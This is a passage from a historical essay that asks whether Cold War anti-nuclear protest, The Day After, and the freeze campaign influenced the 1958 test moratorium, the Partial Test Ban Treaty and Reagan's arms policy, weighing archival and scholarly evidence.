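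The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. By then the Partial Test Ban Treaty had given people another reason to relax, so the missile crisis does not explain the whole decline. But the crisis does show that a terrifying event can leave people more confident in their leaders if the leaders appear to have dealt with it.

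Two near-misses in 1983 could not have affected the public at the time. On 26 September a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, and the public did not learn of it until the 1990s. Six weeks later NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Physics World's *The Day After 35 years later* says the Soviets suspected it was a cover for war preparations, while Overpeck writes that the Soviet military nearly mistook it for a first strike. Historians still disagree about how alarmed Moscow was.

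The autumn of 1983 was therefore dangerous, and protest in Europe peaked at the same time, but this was mostly a coincidence. The marchers were responding to the date the missiles were due, and knew nothing about Petrov or the Soviet reaction to Able Archer.

A near-miss can influence the public only if people learn of it. A secret one may still influence leaders, but only after someone tells them about it. Reagan's *Diary Entry* for 18 November 1983, a week after the Able Archer exercise ended, calls the Soviets "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. The entry does not mention Able Archer, and American intelligence took months to work out how Moscow had reacted to it. The entry does describe a "most sobering" briefing on the plans for nuclear war, which explains the president's mood at least as well as the exercise does.

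### *The Day After*

Films about nuclear war offer a better test of whether fear produces protest, because researchers knew the broadcast date in advance and could question people before and after it. On Sunday 20 November 1983, the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Overpeck puts the audience at about 100 million, in 46 percent of homes with a television and 62 percent of those watching anything at the time. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) gives a lower figure of over 80 million.

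Freeze groups had high hopes for ABC's film *The Day After*, which aired soon after the Senate rejected the freeze. One campaigner boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Activists organised viewing parties and vigils, and members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast.

The results disappointed them. Crossen and colleagues ran random national telephone surveys before and after the film on the same evening, and found some rallying around Reagan but no change in views about armaments or nuclear war. Fiske's *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) cites 14 papers that found the film had no effect on policy preferences, whether researchers questioned people minutes or months afterwards. People thought about nuclear war more and pictured its aftermath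 more bleakly, but the extra attention faded after several weeks.

One reason opinion did not shift is that the freeze was already so popular that few people were left to convert. The same-evening surveys could also measure only the effect of the broadcast itself, and would miss much of the effect of the controversy before it. Newspapers and television had been discussing the film for weeks, so anyone persuaded by that publicity would have changed their answer before the first call.

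Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned a sample of households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and did find substantial changes. Many appeared in both viewers and non-viewers, which suggests that the publicity caused much of the change. People were less confident afterwards that their own political actions could help prevent a war. They were also more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had seen the film.

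People who say they intend to act do not always do so. Fiske found that viewers who contacted anti-nuclear groups mostly wanted information, and that there was no flood of calls or letters to the government. Overpeck describes thousands of phone calls, which took the White House switchboard a day to count, but this is a tiny number for an audience of 100 million. Powell's yearly average for people expecting nuclear war was slightly lower in 1983 than in 1982. This comparison is weak evidence of the film's effect, because the film aired only in the last six weeks of 1983, but it does show that expectations of war were not rising when the film appeared.

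The film's content may explain why so little happened. The producers wanted it to look apolitical and cut a reference to the Pershing missiles in Europe. The film showed a catastrophe without suggesting anything viewers could do about it. Fiske's review found that activists held only slightly stronger anti-nuclear opinions than other Americans. They differed mainly in that they thought about nuclear war often and believed that citizens could prevent it. The film made people think about nuclear war more but, if Schofield and Pavelchak are right, weakened their belief that they could prevent it.

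Reagan had watched the film at Camp David in October. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October, he wrote that it "left me greatly depressed" and concluded that the country had to do everything possible "to have a deterrent" and prevent a nuclear war. By 18 November he was calling the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planning to "take it over" as an argument for existing policy. Secretary of State George Shultz made that case on ABC straight after the broadcast. West Germany voted for the new missiles two days later, and deployment began that week.

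Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, credits the events of that autumn, including the film, with a "stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Reagan's diary supports the claim that the film upset him, but it does not show that the film changed his mind about weapons. He may have changed his policy for other reasons.

British television provides a weaker comparison, because neither of two BBC dramas about nuclear attack can have caused either peak in British protest. In 1965 the BBC withheld *The War Game*, Peter Watkins's drama about an attack on Britain, because it judged the film too horrifying to broadcast. Cinemas and peace groups showed it instead, and the BBC did not broadcast it until 1985. Nobody can know how it would have affected a national audience in 1965, when the movement was already in decline. *Threads*, about the destruction of Sheffield, drew nearly seven million viewers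 in September 1984, but British protest had reached its second peak the year before.

Officials nevertheless took such films seriously. Eisenhower's cabinet discussed *On the Beach* in December 1959, and the civil defence director called it "very harmful" because it made people feel hopeless. American evidence from 1983 supports his claim about hopelessness, but people who feel hopeless are not very likely to protest.

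### When experts take the argument outside

Meyer builds on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's observation that the losers in a political fight have an interest in bringing in new participants. Experts who disagree about nuclear weapons usually expect a hearing inside government and see no need for a public campaign, which is slow and unpredictable. But a new weapon, a newly discovered danger or the collapse of arms talks can leave one side feeling shut out. When that side takes its case to the public, activists who were already campaigning suddenly gain respectable allies and a large audience.

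If Meyer is right, a split among experts should produce protest even without a shock, while a shock alone should produce little.

| Period | Shock | Split among experts and politicians | Protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–58 | Bravo, then repeated fallout | Growing; prominent scientists and the Democratic candidate for president in 1956 challenged testing | Grew |
| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | Little in public | Shrank afterwards |
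| 1969 | None | Deep; the Senate only narrowly approved missile defences | Small campaign |
| 1979–82 | False alarms, new missiles, talk of surviving nuclear war | Deep; former senior officials backed the freeze | Grew very fast |
| November 1983 | *The Day After* | Still deep | No new surge |

The missile crisis clearly supports Meyer's explanation. So does the early freeze campaign. Its supporters included George Kennan, who had designed America's Cold War policy of containment, and William Colby, a former CIA director. Roger Molander, who had worked on arms control in the White House, founded Ground Zero to educate the public about nuclear war.

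Boyer describes the missile defence debate of 1969 as one mainly among strategists, columnists and a small group of arms control specialists. Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser, complained in 1967 that the public hardly seemed to care. So a serious split among experts isn't enough to cause mass protest, though protest against the Vietnam War was drawing the same people.

Meyer's account is also weak on how protests begin. The Japanese petition of 1954 owed little to American officials who had lost an argument in Washington. Forsberg launched the freeze from outside government, before well-known figures endorsed it. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced their freeze resolution in March 1982, sixteen months after the vote in western Massachusetts. In that case, protest helped to divide politicians as well as being helped by their divisions.

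Experts who have lost a policy debate seem better at enlarging a movement than at starting one. They may also persuade people that action can work, which *The Day After* did not do. When a former CIA director says that a freeze is workable, it is easier to believe that nuclear war is preventable and that signing a petition might help.

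## Did protest bring about the test moratorium and the Partial Test Ban Treaty?

The United States government began looking into a halt to hydrogen bomb tests in April 1954, about five weeks after the Bravo test spread fallout across the Pacific. It took four more years to stop testing and nine to sign a treaty. Secret American papers from these years record officials arguing frankly about public opinion. The papers are much stronger evidence that protest was a cause of the moratorium than that it was a cause of the treaty.

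### Refusals, 1954–57

The idea of halting nuclear tests reached the White House before there was any mass protest. On 5 February 1954, more than three weeks before the Bravo test, Thomas Murray raised it with Eisenhower. Murray was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that built and tested American bombs. An official *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956) lists what followed. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on 2 April. At about the same time, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles suggested exploring an end to hydrogen bomb tests, and Eisenhower ordered a study. By late June, Dulles opposed a moratorium and the National Security Council had rejected it.

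That October a British official, speaking for Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden, suggested offering Moscow a moratorium anyway, purely for the propaganda advantage the West would gain when Moscow refused. Dulles rejected the idea, then talked the French premier out of proposing a moratorium at the United Nations. In May 1955 he approved the position that the United States should stop testing only as part of a comprehensive disarmament agreement with safeguards.

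Eisenhower's next proposal after Atoms for Peace was Open Skies, a July 1955 plan for the superpowers to let each other's aircraft fly over their territory. The Soviet Union rejected it two weeks later, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023).

Wittner points to a 1957 White House meeting at which weapons scientists argued for more tests and Eisenhower answered that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". But Eisenhower did not stop testing. Two days after the meeting, he predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" at a news conference, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*. The scientists had given him a new public argument for testing, since developing clean bombs would require tests. The "cross of atoms" remark therefore shows that he was worried about appearances but had not yet changed his decision.

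### How Eisenhower's government decided to stop

In March 1958 American intelligence expected the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to announce a halt to Soviet tests within days. Dulles writes in *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* that he suggested Eisenhower announce a halt before Khrushchev did, because a Soviet announcement would put Washington in an awkward position before world opinion. The American halt would last two years and begin after that summer's Pacific tests, code-named Hardtack. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, strongly opposed this, as did Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought allies might conclude that the Americans were frightened. Dulles dropped the proposal. *Memorandum for the Record by Goodpaster* notes that Strauss told the White House the next day that Dulles had come to share his view.

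So as late as 25 March, the arguments about world opinion had failed. Khrushchev announced his halt on 31 March, having just finished a large series of tests. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, mocked the timing, but the United States also offered to work with Moscow on the technical problems of policing a halt. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange suggests that much of this was a contest for publicity. Eisenhower had also liked the idea of a high-level conference at the United Nations because it might "make Khrushchev squirm".

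The technical advice had also changed. Eisenhower had heard mostly from the AEC and its weapons laboratories until the Soviet satellite Sputnik shocked Americans in October 1957. He then appointed James Killian as his science adviser and brought a committee of scientists into the White House. In late March, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported on whether the United States could detect Soviet tests and what each side would lose by stopping. By late April, Killian's committee had concluded that an inspected halt after Hardtack would serve America's military interest, since the United States was ahead in warhead design and five more years of testing would bring only marginal improvements.

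This gave Eisenhower a reason to stop testing that did not depend on the protests. It also weakened the main objection, since Strauss and the Pentagon could no longer present their view as the scientific one. But it was not the main reason Dulles gave. *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958) describes his meeting with disarmament advisers on 26 April. He warned them that the United States might lose Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom over the next few years unless it did something to show it favoured reducing arms. He asked whether further refinement of the weapons was worth "moral isolation", and mentioned popular pressure for disarmament in West Germany. The Struggle Against Atomic Death had begun there in March, and the first Aldermaston march had taken place in Britain three weeks before the meeting.

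Strauss doubted that a halt would help much with world opinion, since even the goodwill from Atoms for Peace had soon disappeared. Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defense, predicted fairly accurately that a halt would only lead to a new quarrel about inspection in which the Americans would look obstructive. Dulles nevertheless told Eisenhower in a secret State Department memorandum that "slight military gains appear to be outweighed by the political losses", and recommended a conditional suspension.

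Greene (1958), in *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*, records that in July the two men discussed "growing pressure" to stop testing. Eisenhower thought he would probably have to make a political decision soon, so he was inclined to tell the AEC to add to Hardtack any tests it really needed, which meant that the pressure led to more tests in the short term.

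The most revealing papers date from the following month. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, and the AEC commissioner Willard Libby had sent a message suggesting two ways Washington might avoid being "forced by public opinion into a complete test cessation". It could cap the fallout from each side's tests, or ban tests that spread fallout and let everyone test underground. In *Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter*, Herter passed on the State Department's reply that these proposals were politically inadequate. The department said the Soviets would reject them and keep exploiting the issue, and that they would do nothing to stop other countries from developing bombs.

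Dulles met officials from the Pentagon, the AEC and the CIA, along with the science advisers, in early August. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said that he recognised the importance of testing, wanted it to continue, and had at first favoured the underground plan, but would still recommend suspending all tests. He thought the United States would otherwise look like a militaristic nation "without friends and allies". Japan and India could not support it, he said, and neither would the governments likely to come to power in Britain and West Germany.

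In process tracing, this is close to smoking-gun evidence. Dulles was speaking in secret, regretted his own conclusion, and said he was overriding his own preference because of the expected reaction abroad. He might have exaggerated the danger to win over colleagues, but Quarles, who thought stopping would hurt the United States militarily, accepted Dulles's judgement of the politics. On 22 August Eisenhower changed US policy, announcing that the country would suspend testing for a year from the start of negotiations that autumn.

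Quarles also pointed to the talks in Geneva, where Soviet and Western experts had spent the summer discussing how to detect tests. He said that by starting those talks, the United States had by implication committed itself to stop testing if the experts could agree on inspection, and that it could not now back out. McCone, who had replaced Strauss at the AEC, did not think Washington had committed itself to anything. But Killian agreed that the problem was no longer radiation but the position the Geneva talks had created. Eisenhower had offered the technical talks in April partly as a public relations move, and within four months the offer had narrowed his choices.

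Even so, these papers do not show that protest caused the moratorium. Dulles spoke of allies and world opinion, but did not name SANE, CND or any other campaign. Public hostility to testing also came from Soviet propaganda, from governments such as Nehru's and from fallout itself. The campaigns were only the organised part of that hostility, though in Britain, West Germany and Japan they were hard for a government to miss.

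In April the British government also made a strategic demand, refusing to give up testing unless Congress allowed it to receive American weapons data. Congress changed the law that summer, and in August Dulles gave this as the reason Britain was willing to accept a halt. Without that bargain, Britain might not have stopped testing, despite the marches at Aldermaston.

### Why the moratorium lasted, and why it ended

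Washington entered the negotiations with low expectations. *Memorandum of Conversation* records that in the autumn of 1958 Dulles wanted to make sure the Soviets took the blame for any breakdown. He would have liked the United States to hold small underground tests if it could do so without damaging its foreign relations. Here again, he was worried about appearances. Around the turn of the year, however, Eisenhower told Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that he would stop making a test ban depend on progress in wider disarmament, according to the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. This was a real change, because that condition had been the core of American policy since 1955.

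The talks then stalled over underground tests. The experts in Geneva had considered a network of 650 monitoring stations that could identify explosions down to 1 kiloton, and one of 170 stations that would be 90 percent reliable down to 5 kilotons. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) McCone had pointed out that these estimates rested on a single underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of 1957. According to *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1958), Teller told Strauss in December 1958 that the American scientists had misjudged how easy such tests were to detect. Teller wanted to keep testing, but new seismic data also made detection look harder.

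Eisenhower and Macmillan therefore discussed a narrower ban, on atmospheric tests alone, in March 1959. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, it would need only a few control posts and some aircraft flights, and would apparently still discourage other countries from developing weapons. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, saying that the two governments had "a tremendous investment in the Geneva Conference in terms of world opinion". The remark shows why Britain would not let the talks collapse, but it doesn't show that opinion dictated the narrower ban. Eisenhower offered Khrushchev an atmospheric ban that April, and Khrushchev refused.

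The American pledge expired at the end of 1959, and the United States declared itself free to resume testing. It still held no tests in 1960, though the military wanted them. Wittner says none of the three governments dared to resume. That is a reasonable reading of the American case, but officials also hoped for a treaty and expected to need better detection first. France, which had made no pledge, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 despite protests in Africa and elsewhere.

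On 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing. Western opinion had not stopped it. Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks later but did not resume atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union. Wittner quotes Secretary of State Dean Rusk warning Kennedy of a "serious political reaction" if testing resumed, and Kennedy agreed. Together with Adrian Fisher's recollection about the pickets, this is decent evidence that public opposition changed Kennedy's decision, though only about when to test.

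Preparation must also account for some of the eight-month delay. In 1958 an AEC general had told Dulles that the laboratories needed two years to prepare a series in the Pacific. By 1961 the test teams had been idle for almost three years, and Washington had to ask Britain for the use of Christmas Island. Still, the contrast between the two kinds of test suggests that protest played a part, because the public feared fallout and Kennedy suffered little politically for tests that produced almost none.

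### Norman Cousins between Kennedy and Khrushchev

In November 1962, a few weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy asked Norman Cousins, the editor of *The Saturday Review* and co-chair of SANE, to persuade Khrushchev that he sincerely wanted a test ban. Cousins saw Khrushchev twice, and Kuznick says in *Peace For All Time* that the second visit, in the spring of 1963, helped to break a deadlock over inspections on Soviet territory. Khrushchev had offered up to three inspections a year and believed Washington would accept that number, while the Americans were asking for seven.

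By Wittner's account, Cousins then persuaded Kennedy to make a speech breaking with past hostility, and Cousins wrote part of it. Kennedy gave the speech at American University in June 1963 and used it to announce new talks in Moscow. In *Looking Back*, Wittner calls Cousins's role "critical". Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings, thinks historians have overlooked an important contribution by Cousins, but also says Cousins played "only a small part".

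The smaller estimate of the movement's influence seems safer. Kennedy recruited Cousins, so the errands show a movement leader helping a president do what he already wanted to do, not a movement pushing a reluctant president. That is still influence, and the speech may have made it easier for Khrushchev to agree, but Kennedy could have sent someone else.

Former officials have given the campaigners more credit. Wittner quotes McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, agreeing with the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, that the treaty "was achieved primarily by world opinion". Jerome Wiesner gave most of the credit for moving Kennedy to SANE, Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling. Their agreement deserves some weight because these men were close to the decision. But they gave these verdicts afterwards, and Wiesner was sympathetic to a test ban, so their testimony is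 weaker evidence than Dulles's reluctant advice of August 1958. Wittner's main evidence for 1963 includes nothing comparable from Kennedy's files.

### Germany, Cuba and China

The main rival account hardly mentions protest. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) sets out the historian Marc Trachtenberg's argument that the treaty was part of a settlement over Germany. Khrushchev demanded in 1958 and again in 1961 that Western forces leave West Berlin. In Trachtenberg's view, he was signalling fear that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons and then try to undo the country's division. Rusk thought Moscow might treat such a move as a cause for war.

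By mid-1961 Kennedy was considering a trade in which the Soviets would guarantee Western rights in Berlin and West Germany would renounce the bomb, but he was unwilling to force this on an ally. The Cuban missile crisis made another arrangement possible by persuading Khrushchev that confrontation was no longer useful. A test ban would make it much harder for any non-nuclear country that signed it to develop a bomb, without singling out West Germany. The American and Soviet governments reached an unwritten understanding that West Berlin would be safe as long as West Germany stayed non-nuclear. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer accepted the treaty partly because he depended on the Americans, who promised to keep a large force in his country more or less permanently.

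The Kennedy administration was also worried about China. Bundy called a Chinese bomb "the greatest single threat to the status quo over the next few years", and when Averell Harriman went to Moscow in July 1963 to negotiate the treaty, Kennedy told him to find out whether Khrushchev would help prevent one. Khrushchev showed no interest. But the alliance between Moscow and Beijing was publicly breaking up that month, while Chinese and Soviet party delegations held bitter talks in Moscow. Khrushchev now had little reason to refuse an agreement with the West for China's sake, and some reason to want one.

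China policy looks like a weak explanation for the treaty, since Beijing refused to sign and tested a bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964. France did not sign either. The German argument is stronger because West Germany signed within weeks. But it depends on understandings that Trachtenberg says "lay just below the surface", and the treaty's text does not mention Germany. Historians who demand a document showing that marchers influenced Kennedy should demand equally direct evidence that concerns about Germany did. Trachtenberg can, however, point to exchanges in which American and Soviet officials linked Germany to the test ban.

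Dulles's worries in 1958 were also strategic, since he was afraid of losing allies and bases, but they still involved public opinion. He thought voters in allied countries objected to American testing strongly enough to want to break with the United States over it, although their governments did not.

### The price of ratification

The treaty still had to pass the Senate. With Kennedy's encouragement, Cousins helped organise a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which gathered endorsements and paid for advertisements. Knopf expects friendly campaigners to be useful again at this late stage.

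Kennedy also needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who set four conditions. The government would have to test vigorously underground, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and get better at detecting Soviet cheating. Kennedy gave the Senate these assurances in writing. Cameron reports that Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told senators the treaty might even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing.

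On 24 September 1963 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the two-thirds it needed. That margin makes it hard to argue that the Citizens Committee was indispensable, though the committee may have made doubtful senators more comfortable. The military's support probably won more votes, and in return the military got underground tests. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, writes that those tests became "a routine event" under the treaty.

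### Timing and the missing underground ban

The explanations can be compared by what each would lead us to expect.

| Explanation | Talks and halt in 1958 | Treaty in summer 1963 | Underground tests left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest and public opinion | Good fit | Poor fit, since pressure had been strong for years | Partial fit, since fallout caused the fear but campaigners wanted all tests to end |
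| Germany, China and the aftermath of Cuba | Poor fit | Good fit | Poor fit, since a full ban would have hindered new nuclear states more |
| Disputes over detection | Partial fit, since new advice made a halt look enforceable | Poor fit, since the dispute was years old | Good fit |
| Kennedy's diplomacy | No bearing | Good fit | Partial fit, since he took the agreement he could get |

The official American explanation for leaving out underground tests is that they were hard to detect. LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025) reproduces a government history which says that seismic signals alone could not distinguish a significant number of underground explosions from earthquakes. Washington therefore insisted on some on-site inspections, while Moscow said it could detect tests without them. The dispute was genuine, but it suited people who wanted to go on testing. Teller and Libby had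 suggested the underground exemption in 1958, before the worst of the detection problem was known, because it might satisfy the public and save the weapons programme. Public fear of fallout therefore probably helped to shape the treaty, although in a way that few campaigners would have chosen.

The treaty's timing is harder to credit to protest. The West offered the Soviet Union an atmospheric test ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev rejected it each time before accepting one in July 1963. By then the Western movements were no longer growing, and the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet break with China explain his change of mind much better than marches in London or New York do.

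By 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over tests for nearly five years. When Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted an agreement after the Cuban missile crisis, most of one was ready. Without public hostility to fallout, Eisenhower would probably have kept treating a test ban as one part of a disarmament package that Moscow was never going to accept, and Kennedy and Khrushchev might have had to find a different agreement to sign.

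## Did the freeze campaign change Reagan's nuclear policy?

The officials who came to Washington with Reagan in January 1981 felt less need than Dulles had to take account of world opinion. By that November the administration included 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish group that had led the opposition to President Carter's arms control efforts, and Reagan was one of them. Wittner, who interviewed many Reagan officials for an article in Boston Review, quotes Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, dismissing the idea that treaties with Moscow could make the world safer. Even Eugene Rostow, who ran the government's arms control agency, called the experience of SALT "painful and unsatisfactory". Reagan meanwhile planned to raise annual defence spending from $162 billion in 1981 to $343 billion in 1986, according to Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength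 or Strength Through Peace?*

Three years later, Reagan said on television that he supported "a zero option for all nuclear arms". During those years, the freeze had become one of the most popular causes in American politics. Historians disagree about whether the campaign changed his position or he would have reached it anyway.

### The White House campaign against the freeze

Officials paid little attention to the freeze at first. Until the end of 1981 they worried more about protest in Europe, according to *The SDI* (Santese, 2023), which is based on White House files. That changed in March 1982, when Senators Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution and the national press began to cover the movement seriously.

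Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes private memos from the following month. Red Cavaney, who worked in the White House office that dealt with interest groups, warned that the freeze was likely to crowd out every public issue except jobs. He doubted that the White House could neutralise it and advised against mocking people who believed in it. William Clark, the national security adviser, thought the freeze might be the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge".

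Clark's deputy, Robert McFarlane, chaired an interdepartmental group working against the freeze from spring 1982 until about late spring 1983. Its members came from the CIA, the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the government's overseas information agency. McFarlane recalled requiring everyone in the room, and all their deputies, to make at least four public appearances within thirty days. In each city they had to cover a college, a civic group, a drive-time radio programme and another talk show. He said the effort was so large because the freeze could reduce support in Congress for the administration's new nuclear weapons and hurt Reagan in the 1984 election.

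Other parts of the White House campaign against the freeze were rougher. In November 1982 Reagan said that foreign agents had helped organise the big demonstrations, but an FBI report released the following March found that Moscow did not directly control or manipulate the movement. An anonymous memo that circulated in the White House in December 1982 recommended using abortion to divide the Catholic bishops, who had become some of the movement's most respectable allies. Cavaney assumed that nearly all evangelical Christians would side with Reagan, but a later poll found that they favoured a freeze by about three to one. Reagan's "evil empire" speech to a convention of evangelicals in March 1983 was partly an attempt to win them back. He told them he would agree to a freeze "if only we could freeze the Soviets' global desires".

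The private memos are strong evidence that the White House felt threatened. But most of them recommend publicity, and a government can run a large publicity campaign because it doesn't intend to change its policy. James Cicconi, an aide to the White House chief of staff, argued for adopting the language of a freeze to "win the propaganda battle". Peterson concludes that the freeze mattered to the White House more as domestic politics than as foreign policy, and that officials never seriously considered the proposal. He is right about the proposal, but it is harder to tell whether fear of the freeze changed other decisions.

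### Softer words and the start of talks

Reagan's language changed first. In October 1981 he told reporters that he could imagine a nuclear exchange limited to the battlefield in Europe. At a news conference on 31 March 1982 he said that a nuclear war would have no winners, but he also rejected a freeze, arguing that the Soviet Union was ahead. In a radio address on 17 April he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told those protesting against nuclear war that he was with them.

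Ground Zero Week began the next day, and people in 650 communities attended talks, films and vigils about nuclear war. White House staff had been following the preparations closely, so the timing is unlikely to have been an accident. McFarlane's group cannot have produced the new language, though, because Clark did not propose a coordinated campaign until 22 April. Some conservatives thought the change had gone too far. Terry Dolan, who ran a conservative political action committee, complained in July that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration", rather than the reverse.

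Reagan set out his proposal for Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) in a speech at Eureka College in Illinois on 9 May 1982, and the talks opened that summer. Santese links the speech to the first meeting of the group against the freeze, which wanted Reagan to show quickly that he shared the public's fears. She argues that he had to announce an offer before completing the arms build-up he thought he needed to negotiate from strength. According to Griffith's summary, Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade* similarly claims that activists brought forward Reagan's timetable for talks.

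But Reagan had promised strategic arms talks in November 1981, when his officials still considered the American freeze campaign a minor matter. In March 1982, before the group existed, the arms control agency was also writing to Clark about how to start the talks. The freeze is therefore more likely to have influenced the date and prominence of the offer than the decision to negotiate. Even its effect on the date is uncertain, because nobody knows when Reagan would have made the offer without it.

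The offer was also hard for Moscow to accept because it called for deep cuts in land-based missiles, where the Soviet Union was strongest. According to the historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Maar cites, most observers thought it was meant to stall arms control. The journalist Strobe Talbott suggested that STALL would be a better acronym than START. This fits Knopf's finding that protest does more to start talks than to shape them.

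### The freeze resolution in Congress

Forsberg and the other organisers had planned to spend several years building local support before going to Congress, but politicians moved sooner and the campaign had to follow them. The text Kennedy and Hatfield introduced was already weaker than Forsberg's demand for an immediate halt. It called for the two governments to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze, and then to pursue reductions.

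In August 1982, after nine hours of debate and heavy lobbying by the White House, the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. That November, 26 representatives who had tended to support Reagan lost their seats, and the new House took up the freeze again in March 1983.

The freeze resolution passed the House in May by 278 votes to 149, but by then it meant very little. Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, reports that the text grew from 16 lines to 152 as members added qualifications. Leon Panetta, a California Democrat, told colleagues that both hawks and doves could "interpret anything you want" in it. The resolution would not have bound Reagan even in its original form, and the Senate rejected its own version that autumn.

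Within weeks of passing the resolution, the House also voted for money for the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads. Maar takes this as proof that many members liked the idea of a freeze but weren't really committed to it. Cortright agrees that the resolution did nothing to slow the build-up, but thinks it helped the movement because people heard that the House had endorsed a freeze. Even if he is right, the vote on the resolution is weak evidence that the movement influenced policy, and the fight over the MX is much better evidence.

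### How the MX became a bargaining chip

Carter's government had planned to build 200 MX missiles and keep moving them among shelters spread over 25,000 square miles of Utah and Nevada, so that Soviet planners would not know where they were. Ranchers, environmentalists, Native American communities and peace groups objected. In May 1981 the Mormon church, which is based in Utah, joined them. Reagan abandoned the shelters that October and reduced the planned number of missiles to 100, but he still wanted the missile.

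SANE, the Council for a Livable World and the citizens' lobby Common Cause then tried to persuade Congress not to pay for the missile. Their lobbyists met in Washington every week and told activists around the country which votes were coming. The activists wrote to their representatives and sought coverage in local newspapers and on local radio. Cortright, then at SANE, says lobbyists got access to members of Congress largely because of this pressure from their districts. The coalition lost many of the votes, but at the end of 1982 Congress refused to release money for the missile.

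This defeat gave moderates in Congress bargaining power. Democratic Representative Al Gore, Republican Senator William Cohen, and several others offered to support some MX missiles if Reagan would negotiate more seriously. A member who had just voted for a freeze could then vote for a missile and tell constituents that the vote had secured progress on arms control. By late 1983 the administration had accepted proposals from Congress for a more flexible position at START, including a "build-down", in which each side would retire old warheads as it deployed new ones. In 1985 Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles.

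Several senior officials later confirmed that the administration needed arms control to get funding for its weapons. McFarlane told Boston Review that money for weapons required political support, which required "an arms control policy worthy of the name". Secretary of State George Shultz wrote in his memoir that, after the 1984 election, he warned Reagan that Congress would not support key weapons without meaningful negotiations.

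The fight over the MX also made an agreement more attractive on military grounds. Shultz told a conference at Princeton that the United States basically could not deploy new land-based missiles, which was a reason to push hard for a treaty reducing the Soviet ones. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's last secretary of defense, agreed that the trouble with the MX had "tended to drive the arms control process". The American weakness that made a treaty desirable came partly from Congress, whose members were under pressure from activists, though a realist could call the desire for a treaty ordinary strategic interest.

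Protest was only one reason for the reduction from 200 missiles to 50. Reagan made the first cut, although opposition in Utah and Nevada had helped make the original plan impossible. Many members of Congress also doubted that the Pentagon had found a safe place for the missile. Cortright admits that the MX was easy to oppose and might have failed even without protest. The recession, with unemployment at 10.8 percent at the end of 1982, also made expensive weapons less popular.

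Disarmament groups rejected the trade because it gave the administration money for a missile they wanted to stop. The new American position also did not produce an agreement. Soviet negotiators suspended the talks at the end of 1983, after the first American missiles arrived in Europe, and Cortright concedes that they remained largely deadlocked until Gorbachev came to power. The MX fight is still the best-documented case of the movement changing Reagan's nuclear policy, because Congress withheld MX funding and he changed his negotiating position to get it.

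### The speech of January 1984

In a televised address on relations with the Soviet Union on 16 January 1984, Reagan said the two countries had "common interests", above all in avoiding war and reducing arms (Reagan Library, *January 16, 1984*, 1984). He ended with a passage he had written himself, in which an ordinary Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, shelter from the rain with an American couple and talk about their children and jobs.

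Wittner connects the speech to protest in Europe. He says Shultz and Reagan were rattled because a compromise offer on the Euromissiles had failed and demonstrations had grown. The coming election gave Reagan another reason to sound conciliatory. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted Reagan's re-election plan, recalled that public fear of nuclear war was still "a huge vulnerability". A file list in the Reagan Library's *Presidential Address* shows that McFarlane and Michael Deaver, who managed Reagan's public image, sent Reagan a memo about the speech.

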